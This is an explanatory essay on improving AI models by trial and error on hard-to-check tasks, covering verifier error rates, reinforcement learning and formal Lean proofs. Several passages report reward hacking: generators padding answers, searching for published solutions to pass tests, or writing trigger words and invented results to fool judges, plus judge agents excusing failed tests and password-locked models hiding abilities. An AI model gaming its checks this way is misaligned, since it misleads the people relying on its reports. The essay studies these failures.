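# Improving AI by trial and error on tasks that are hard to check

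## Trial and error on tasks that are hard to check

Trial and error is one of the main ways to improve an AI model. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, attempts a task. A person or a computer scores the attempt, and the training process uses the score to adjust the model before the next attempt. If a computer can do the scoring, this cycle can run continuously without human help. Much of models' skill in mathematics and programming comes from this kind of training.

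Many tasks have no such score. No program can determine whether a medical answer is sound or whether a research plan is worth two years of work. Developers can still run the cycle on these tasks, using another model or a hurried expert as the judge. But such judges make mistakes, and the cycle reinforces whatever they reward, including bad answers they mistake for good ones.

### The loop and the places it runs

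The model that makes the attempts is the generator (papers on reinforcement learning call it the policy). Whatever scores an attempt is the verifier, be it a program, a second model or a person. The score is a proxy reward, since it stands in for the quality that people want. For the common case in which only the finished answer earns a reward, the aim of training comes down to a short formula, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out roughly as follows:

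J(π) = E[R(x, y)]

Here x is the task, y is the answer that the generator π writes, R is the reward, and E is the average over tasks and answers. The formula has no term for true quality. Where reward and quality differ, the generator can raise R without delivering the intended result, which is called reward hacking. For example, it can pad its answers if the judge scores longer ones higher. Pan and colleagues trace several familiar biases, including the bias toward length, to this same mismatch between the proxy reward and true quality.

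The simplest form of the loop, called best-of-n, samples many attempts and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred is right is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This is the model's pass@k, with k = 100. A perfect verifier would deliver a right answer 87% of the time, while one that picks at random would do so 2% of the time. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to gauge what a model could do at all, and distinguishes it from best-of-n because selection can miss a right answer among the attempts.

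A second form works on one attempt at a time. The verifier points out errors and the generator revises, until the verifier finds no more errors. Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent that Feng, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language this way. Revision can substantially improve a fixed model's results. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that one such pipeline solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, well above what the same models managed without it. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a similar system, Rethlas, as a mathematician paired with a referee. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, produced a correct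 one in 44 minutes. Liu helped build Rethlas and chose the cases, so they show that the loop can help but not how often it does. The referee is also a language model and can make mistakes.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the generator. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator writes a group of, say, sixteen attempts at the same problem, and the verifier scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) worked out that this update strengthens a habit, such as a certain shortcut, if it appears more often in successes than in failures. The algorithm never identifies which step caused a success,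 so a habit that only raises the verifier's score can grow in the same way as one that solves the problem.

A verifier's error therefore does more harm in training than elsewhere. During selection or revision it spoils one answer, but reinforcement learning builds it into the model's weights, where it also affects tasks that nobody was scoring.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Some of what the loop gains was already in the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability that it has or nearly has. The UK's AI Security Institute lists several techniques for this in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers and guided revision. It cites research that found the gains comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. Further training can also elicit abilities, but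 it can teach the model new ones too. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can look identical before training, because a model with a latent ability and a model with none may fail the same test in the same way.

Their proposal is to count information. They define the excess description length of a training run as

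EDL = Σ [ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − L_test(θ*)]

The first term is the model's prediction error on training example i when that example first appears in training, and the second is the finished model's average error on fresh examples. The difference, summed over the training set, measures how much generally useful information the model gained from the data. If very little information produces a large jump in performance, the model probably had the ability already. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example are enough to elicit much of what the model can do. Similarly, in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between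 the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

An earlier experiment is less encouraging for tasks that are hard to check. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, but they warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without them. People who cannot tell good work from bad often lack such demonstrations.

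Since Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or elicits ones it already has. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Training had made good answers more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve at all.

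Later work supports much of this. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school-mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training but right afterwards. When they sampled the untrained model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. They also found that short training mostly taught another small model to present its answer in a form the grader could read, though 2,000 further steps raised its accuracy, with formatting set aside, from 30% to 41%. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 released models and split each gain into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more reliably once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries. The third part, after subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved, never added more than 2.1 percentage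 points on any test set.

The case that trial and error teaches models new skills rests on experiments with tighter control over what the model already knew. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a puzzle game so that no model could have seen solutions beforehand. Before training, their model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After training, it solved them all. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a grammar of symbol rewrites, teaching it only single steps. They then rewarded it for reaching a target symbol within a length limit too tight to go one step at a time. Before this reward stage, the model failed every problem on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

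What the model learned shows why the line between eliciting and teaching is blurry. Suppose one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". The trained model rewrites "bae" directly as "a". It could already apply both rules before training but didn't have the shortcut, so one could say that training elicited the steps or that it taught the shortcut. Counting attempts doesn't settle the question, because an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts may look absent if you make far fewer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limit depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training, which seems right. Short training of a capable model mostly elicits what it can already do, though long training with a well-designed reward can go further.

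All of these experiments used tasks with answers that a program could score. They needed to, because pass@k means little without a way to recognise a success. The dispute is therefore unsettled for hard-to-check tasks, and difficult to settle by experiment.

### From answer keys to research agendas

Some tasks are much easier to check than others. A sum or a competition problem with a known answer is easy, because a program can compare the model's number with the correct one. This check still leaves a gap, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind their base model's rare successes on 25 very hard school problems and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them, so the gap was small there. A program can also check every step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, but people still have to make sure that the formal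 statement means what they intended.

An informal proof, written in the mix of English and symbols that mathematicians normally use, has to be checked by a reader who can follow it, and that reader may miss errors. Liu describes a review of a number theory manuscript in which three leading AI systems found no error over twelve rounds. A system designed for checking proofs then found an error, although it ran on an older model than one of the three.

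The standard for a good medical answer is less definite. When a patient asks whether a lingering cough needs a doctor, a physician can quickly spot a dangerous reply, but two competent physicians may disagree about how much to ask first, how strongly to warn, and what to leave out. The patient's recovery would not settle the disagreement, since most coughs go away whatever the reply says.

A scientific hypothesis may have a definite answer but take years to test. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a second to propose but a long trial to test. A research agenda is even harder to check. Experts disagree about whether it is promising, and they may still disagree after several years of results, because the success or failure of a project does not settle whether the agenda behind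 it is good.

Tasks within a single field can fall across much of this range. On its Alignment Science Blog in August 2026, Anthropic separated AI safety failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception or susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), from safety problems such as how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* that much of machine learning research is easy to check, because a researcher who wants a model to train twice as fast can see when the work is halfway there. Patel replied that it takes much longer to see whether a new way of thinking about a problem is useful than whether a training run is faster. Both points seem correct, and they concern different parts of a researcher's work.

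### Why checking is often easier, and why that is no law

The method depends on checking an answer taking less work than producing one, which is often the case. Wei mentions sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but only a glance to check, and the code of a large website, which takes engineers years to write but which any visitor can try out. People can also make checking easier in advance by writing an answer key or a good set of test cases, which takes work once and then makes thousands of checks quick.

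Wei then proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, checks are fast, many checks can run at once, and the score tracks quality closely and can rank solutions by how good they are. This has held up well as a rule of thumb but has little support as a law. The main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, but benchmarks become popular partly because they are easy to check.

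Checking a solution can be as hard as finding one, or harder, even for ordinary tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. In a more extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. The common intuition that solutions are easier to check than to find comes from a class of problems that theorists defined by how easy their solutions are to check.

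A sensible answer to the stopping problem is to send back any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a plainer one, as employers often do with confusing work. This works well as long as the worker is not selecting for work that looks plain but is wrong. An optimising loop can select for such work without any intent to deceive, because it keeps whatever passes. The verifier then has to catch flaws anywhere in the output, because the generator needs only one to get through. The verifier's remaining advantage is that a flaw is usually far easier to confirm, once someone has pointed it out, than it was to find.

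### Attempts too poor to grade

How hard a task is to check also depends on the ability of the model attempting it. Suppose a researcher asks a weak model to reproduce a published experiment and grades the code against a list of requirements. The code does not run, no attempt meets any of the requirements, and the researcher concludes that this kind of work cannot be scored. But the scores are all the same because the attempts are too weak. When a stronger model gets half of the experiment right, the same list separates better attempts from worse ones.

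The puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues shows this happening within one training run. Their check was sound from the start, since a program either passed all its test cases or did not. But every attempt failed, so all the scores in the group were zero, and training stalled because GRPO learns from differences between scores. With partial credit for each test case passed, the model began to improve, but this reward alone soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then went back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of the puzzles and the task looked untrainable, but then it rose abruptly to solving nearly all of them.

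So a lack of progress so far on a hard-to-check task is weak evidence that the task can never be scored. But better proposals do not make a ten-year trial finish sooner or make experts agree on an agenda. Improvement can even make checking harder, since crude errors disappear and subtle ones remain. Nobody would have needed a proof-checking system to find the mistakes in proofs that models wrote in 2023. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, about half of them unverified at the time. Liu reports that within days the company had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu's proof-checking system found mistakes in eleven of the preprints.

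### What is at stake

People can gain from iterating against a score they know to be imperfect. A fallible referee, for example, helped Rethlas reach a proof that a stronger version of its model had got wrong. But the risks go beyond a few bad answers. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current models' tendency to optimise for apparent success mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

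Reviewers have long missed some errors in research, and most fields tolerate this. A forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* acknowledges that later experiments and the behaviour of real systems usually reveal such errors. But it warns that in AI safety research, an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone has found the mistake.

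## Choosing a verifier and measuring its errors

Before running the loop, a developer needs to know which verifiers are available and how often each one is wrong. For a model that fixes software bugs, the verifiers might include the project's existing tests, a language model that reads the proposed fix, user reactions, and a senior engineer who can review fixes for an hour a week. To measure their error rates, the developer takes a random sample of the generator's attempts, asks experts to label each one good or bad without seeing any verifier's score, and runs every verifier on the same sample.

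Evaluating a verifier requires two error rates. The false positive rate, f, is the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Overall accuracy can be high even when one of these rates is also high. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is useless, but it is 98% accurate if only 2% of outputs are good.

Verifiers also differ in whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a program that compared final answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same kind of problem accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Software tests can also accept wrong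 answers. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Some language models even accept answers with no content. Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases about 81% of the time, so it is worth including a few such answers in the test sample.

### Whose outputs and whose labels

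The sample used to measure a verifier's errors has to come from the generator whose answers the verifier will score. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model (its false positive rate) but 83% of those from a stronger one. Strong models' wrong answers are harder to spot because they tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, whereas weak models often contradict themselves.

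Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both models, and the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 60%. Keeping only accepted answers would raise the weak model's accuracy to 56%, but the strong model's only to 63%. A developer who tested the verifier only on the weak model would greatly overestimate how much it would help the strong one.

A verifier's error rate also depends on how hard the problems are. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39% of wrongful rejections on hard problems. The average error rate over easy and hard problems can therefore look low even when the verifier is rejecting the rare correct answers that the loop most needs.

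The experts' labels also contain errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts are good, and that the experts recognise all 20 but also mistake 5% of the bad ones for good. They will label 69 attempts as good, 49 of them wrongly. A perfect verifier would accept only the 20 good attempts, so judged by these labels it would appear to miss 71% of the good work. A worse verifier that made the same mistakes as the experts would get a better score.

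Some questions may have no single correct label. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used test items that 100 people had each labelled, mostly by deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the most contested items, people split almost evenly among the three answers. An error rate measured against the majority's answer on those items is a poor measure of the verifier. It is better to have two experts label each output independently, to report how often they agree, and to keep the cases they cannot settle in a separate group. A verifier cannot achieve an error rate well below the experts' own.

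### Four verifiers for coding agents

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) judges a verifier by its scalability (whether it is practical to run throughout training), its faithfulness (how fully it captures what the user wants) and its robustness (whether its verdicts stay reliable as the generator learns to exploit it). Most existing verifiers meet two of these criteria. Software tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what users want. Language models also scale well and can judge more of what users want, but a generator can learn to fool them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too slow to scale.

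The team tried four kinds of reward, starting with software tests. Some tests checked requirements that weren't in the instructions, so the team built a model-based judge to screen out bad tasks. When the best version of the judge marked a task's tests as matching its instructions, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, according to human labels. Screening still helped on two of three benchmarks. Tasks the generator never solved were much more likely to be defective, so a task that looks too hard may be broken.

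Even with sound tests, the generator could cheat. In about 4% of attempts it searched for the published solution, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall. The team added a monitor that examined the full record of each attempt and penalised such shortcuts, and updated it as new ones appeared. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, while clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer looking only at the tests would have chosen the model that cheated more. These figures may understate cheating, because the monitor used in training also decided which passes were clean, and a pass with a shortcut it missed would count as clean.

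For web pages, the team first used a model that scored source code and screenshots. The generator learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A second judge planned clicks and other actions, ran them in a real browser and scored the results. Training against this judge gave better test scores without the growth in length. When the team used this judge to pick the best of four attempts as training examples, the generator's score in human evaluations rose from 78 to 84.

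The third reward came from users. The team collected 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant, and had a language model classify each reply as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening requests, 20% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users usually move on to the next task. Training the model toward work that users approved and away from work they rejected raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same records. On an internal benchmark the gain was larger, from 14.8% to 28.1%.

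For whole software projects, the team used an agent that turned the specification into a checklist, wrote and ran its own tests, and gave an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the generator's code before scoring it, or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four attempts 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, as measured by each project's original tests. A still more detailed set of rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. Using the agent to filter training data gave a modest benefit. A model trained on 9,139 attempts that the agent had approved scored 23.5 on the final benchmark, against 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of randomly selected attempts. A model trained for longer on all 19,050 attempts, unfiltered, scored 24.8.

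The Qwen team concludes from this work that no fixed reward stays effective as the generator improves. People cannot fully specify what they want, so every reward leaves gaps, and a stronger generator is better at finding them. The verifier therefore has to improve along with the generator. The training run without a monitor fits this account, because its test scores stayed high while its clean performance fell sharply late in training.

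That is good evidence about tests and model judges in coding, though it comes from one company's models. It does not show that every fixed reward must fail. A sound proof checker keeps rejecting invalid proofs however capable the generator becomes. There is also less evidence for the proposed remedy than for the diagnosis, because the monitor was the only one of these verifiers that the team kept updating during training. Still, an error rate measured on an earlier version of the generator may be badly out of date.

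### How many accepted outputs are good

Even an accurate verifier can pass mostly bad work when good work is rare. Let p be the share of the generator's attempts that are good and t the share of good attempts that the verifier accepts. Out of N attempts, the verifier accepts Npt good ones and N(1 − p)f bad ones. The share of accepted outputs that are good is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. The table shows what it would pass from 1,000 attempts, alone or together with a second verifier that has the same error rates.

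| Success rate and checks | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, one verifier | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| p = 0.002, one verifier | 1.9 | 49.9 | 3.7% |
| p = 0.02, two independent verifiers | 18.1 | 2.5 | 88% |
| p = 0.02, two verifiers that share half their false acceptances | 18.1 | 24.5 | 42% |

More sampling does not improve these shares, because N cancels out of the formula. With 10,000 attempts at p = 0.02, the verifier accepts 190 good outputs and 490 bad ones, so still only 28% of the accepted outputs are good. Extra attempts do make it more likely that at least one output passes. A verifier that gives graded scores can do better by ranking the outputs, as long as the best ones get the highest scores.

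When good outputs are rare, lowering f helps much more than raising t. If the verifier accepted every good output, the share in the first row would rise only from 28% to 29%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 66%.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it accepts 5% of the 49 bad outputs that got past the first, leaving about 2.5. If it shares many of the first check's mistakes and accepts half of those outputs, 24.5 remain. In both cases, requiring two acceptances lowers t from 95% to about 90%.

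Kohli measured how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 of the sentence pairs, with the majority of the 100 human labels as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the effective number of votes above about 2.6. Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Some of the overlap in errors may reflect contested human labels, but Kohli found a similar effective number of votes on three other datasets, including one where the task was to pick the better of two answers.

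If the first verifier is a language model, a second language model is therefore a poor second check. A set of tests or an expert is more likely to make mistakes on different outputs. The developer can check this in the labelled sample by taking the bad outputs that one verifier accepted and counting how many the other also accepted.

### The limits of making more attempts

Around 2024, some people hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making many more attempts and keeping whatever passed a verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why this often fails in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests for two sets of short programming problems as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests to find which of the accepted programs were really correct.

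Programs that passed were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. In many cases, a weak model's passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, and no number of attempts by the weak model could close that gap.

The results got worse with more attempts because the mix of problems changed, even though sampling does not change the share for any one problem. Easy problems pass within a few tries, so later attempts go to hard ones, where p is low and a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best policy for all four models in that comparison was to stop after five attempts or fewer. When the harm was large enough, the best policy was to make no attempts.

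The models are now old, and the best number of attempts would differ today. But the ceiling depends on the verifier's false positives, which more sampling cannot remove. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so improving those tests would have helped more than making more attempts.

### Training against a verifier that makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning can tolerate errors that would make selection unreliable, if those errors are random. With p = 0.02 in the example above, only 28% of accepted outputs are good. But a good attempt still earns a reward 95% of the time and a bad one only 5% of the time, so on average training pushes the generator toward good attempts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) summarize this as J = t − f. The generator improves if J is above zero, learns nothing if it is zero and gets worse if it is below. They recommend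 estimating J early, because more computing power cannot fix a run in which J is zero or negative.

Experiments with random errors are fairly encouraging. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Noise rates of up to 20% lowered its final score by no more than about one percentage point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about two, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

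But real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a generator can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but it stopped improving early. In another run, the verifier accepted any answer containing "python". The model began writing what looked like computer code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

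Wrongful rejections did less damage. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as a model trained with a perfect verifier.

Planted errors in simple arithmetic may be easier to exploit than natural ones. In one natural case that Gupta and Joshi review, a model learned to write little except "Thought Process:", an opening that its judge tended to accept. But in another study, weak programming tests raised the training score without lowering accuracy on separate tests, and the errors did not spread over 800 training steps. The survey concludes that the kind of error matters more than its rate. This seems right, though 44 of the 46 training studies it covers used models from the Qwen family. This means measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, and reading accepted outputs for any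 phrase or trick that has become common.

### How many outputs an expert must check

Training logs cannot replace expert labels. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this by comparing two cases. In one, every output the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same logs, and no program that relies only on those logs can distinguish the cases. The proof assumes that the logs contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. An expert supplies that information by reading the outputs. In the paper's language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on labels for some of the accepted outputs reversed the trend.

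The number of labels the developer needs depends on how small an error rate they need to establish. Suppose an expert checks n randomly chosen accepted outputs and finds no bad ones. If the true share of bad outputs among those accepted is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)^n. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. This limit is about 5% for 60 outputs and 1% for 300. If the expert finds one bad output, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

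A small audit can therefore expose a bad verifier but cannot show that a verifier is good. When 72% of accepted outputs are bad, as in the first row of the table, an expert will probably find an error within two checks. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand are bad takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors.

This limit applies to the share of accepted outputs that are bad, not to f, the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts. To estimate f, the expert must label outputs before the verifier filters them, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the verifier accepts 5 of 98 bad outputs, f could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With p = 0.02 and t = 0.95, the share of accepted outputs that are good could then be anywhere from 15% to 49%. Measuring t takes longer, because at that success rate an expert has to read about 50 attempts to find a good one.

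Expert time soon becomes the bottleneck, since the generator can produce thousands of new attempts overnight. If each check takes half an hour, 300 checks take 150 hours, or about four working weeks, and 3,000 take most of a year. An expert who catches only 80% of errors needs a quarter more checks to establish the same limit on the error rate. The result applies only to the generator that produced the sample, so another round of training may require another audit.

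Sending experts only the outputs on which the verifiers disagree saves time and is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on how many remain. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. An expert checking only disagreements would have seen none of those 29.

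## Formal proofs and what a proof checker leaves to people

Formal proofs remove the need for most of this expert labour, because a proof checker can score them. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant, and that gets harder as models write longer and more advanced proofs.

### How a model searches for a formal proof

Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The user first translates the claim into a formal statement, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large library that experts write and review. The user then proves the statement with commands called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove. For example, to prove that for every number n there is a larger prime, the user can use a tactic to introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean keeps a list of the goals that remain, such as showing that p is larger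 than n. Once the list is empty, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to prove theorems in Lean by trial and error. A neural network takes the remaining goals, proposes several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean tries each tactic and returns either a new list of goals or an error. AlphaProof drops the tactics that fail and searches onward from the rest, mostly where the network's estimates are best. A proof loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

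The team first trained AlphaProof's network on general code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Trial and error needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on every success that Lean verified, but not on failed attempts.

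Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 test problems on its first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. This did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. But showing that AlphaProof had solved a particular Olympiad problem required a faithful translation, so experts wrote the Lean statements for the competition by hand, spending more than a day on one combinatorics problem.

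AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of extra training. A language model generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practised on these alongside the original. On 258 past Olympiad problems, this practice raised its success rate from 43.7% with a long search alone to 58.3%.

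Newer systems often write long stretches of Lean at once. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) notes that language models now work as agents that submit code to Lean's compiler, read the error messages, repair the faulty steps and try again. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem this way in eleven days, largely on its own, and that the proof was more than 13 million lines long.

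Two months later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the release on 20 November consisted of about 17.4 million lines of Lean, written with Claude, and a four-page note. By the next day, dozens of volunteers had compiled the code themselves, several separate checkers had accepted the proof, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib had certified both the statement and the proof. Nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers, and Alpöge explained in his note that he had not mastered all the mathematics around it.

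### Whether the statement means what people intended

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people often treat as one when they call a result verified: whether the proof follows from the rules, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and whether the result is new and important. The proof checker's kernel settles only the first.

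Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a short example of the gap in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless translation into Lean might read:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because the natural numbers (ℕ) include zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes it. This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no valid proof and anyone who tried to prove it would soon see the problem.

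A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a faulty version of the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The faulty version tests whether two primes add up to a target by subtracting the target from their sum and checking that the result is 0. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 count as adding up to 20, as well as to every other even number from 6 upward. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written was true. Testing the formula at 20 exposed the problem.

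Such errors also happen by accident. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. They found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including false statements and theorems that were true only because their conditions contradicted each other. Some are the same defect repeated across versions, so the count doesn't give an error rate. Training on theorems with contradictory conditions would reward a generator for using the contradiction instead of doing the intended mathematics.

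Even stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean required care. Lean assigns every function a value at every point, so it gives the zeta function a value at s = 1, where mathematically it has none. Fukui reports that an early Lean version of the hypothesis depended on this arbitrary value. If that value had been zero, that version would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians worked out that it was about −0.98, and Mathlib's current statement excludes the point.

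Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can settle, even in principle, whether a formal statement is faithful to an informal question. To compare the two mechanically, someone would first have to write the question formally, and the same doubt would then apply to that version. Hubert and colleagues did something like this when they had AlphaProof try to prove new translations equivalent to ones experts had written, so the check was only as reliable as the experts' versions.

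This argument seems right if settling the matter means proving it, but it does not rule out a fallible judge. A language model can compare an informal question with a formal statement and look for differences, as a person does. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) used two AI reviewers to check each of 200 Lean statements. One compared the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other looked for loopholes that made it easy to prove or refute. After up to two rounds of repair, neither reviewer objected to 139 of the statements, and the rest had only minor problems. This screening is useful, but AI reviewers can miss the same errors, and someone still has to measure their error rates against experts' judgments.

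### A small amount to read, and few people to read it

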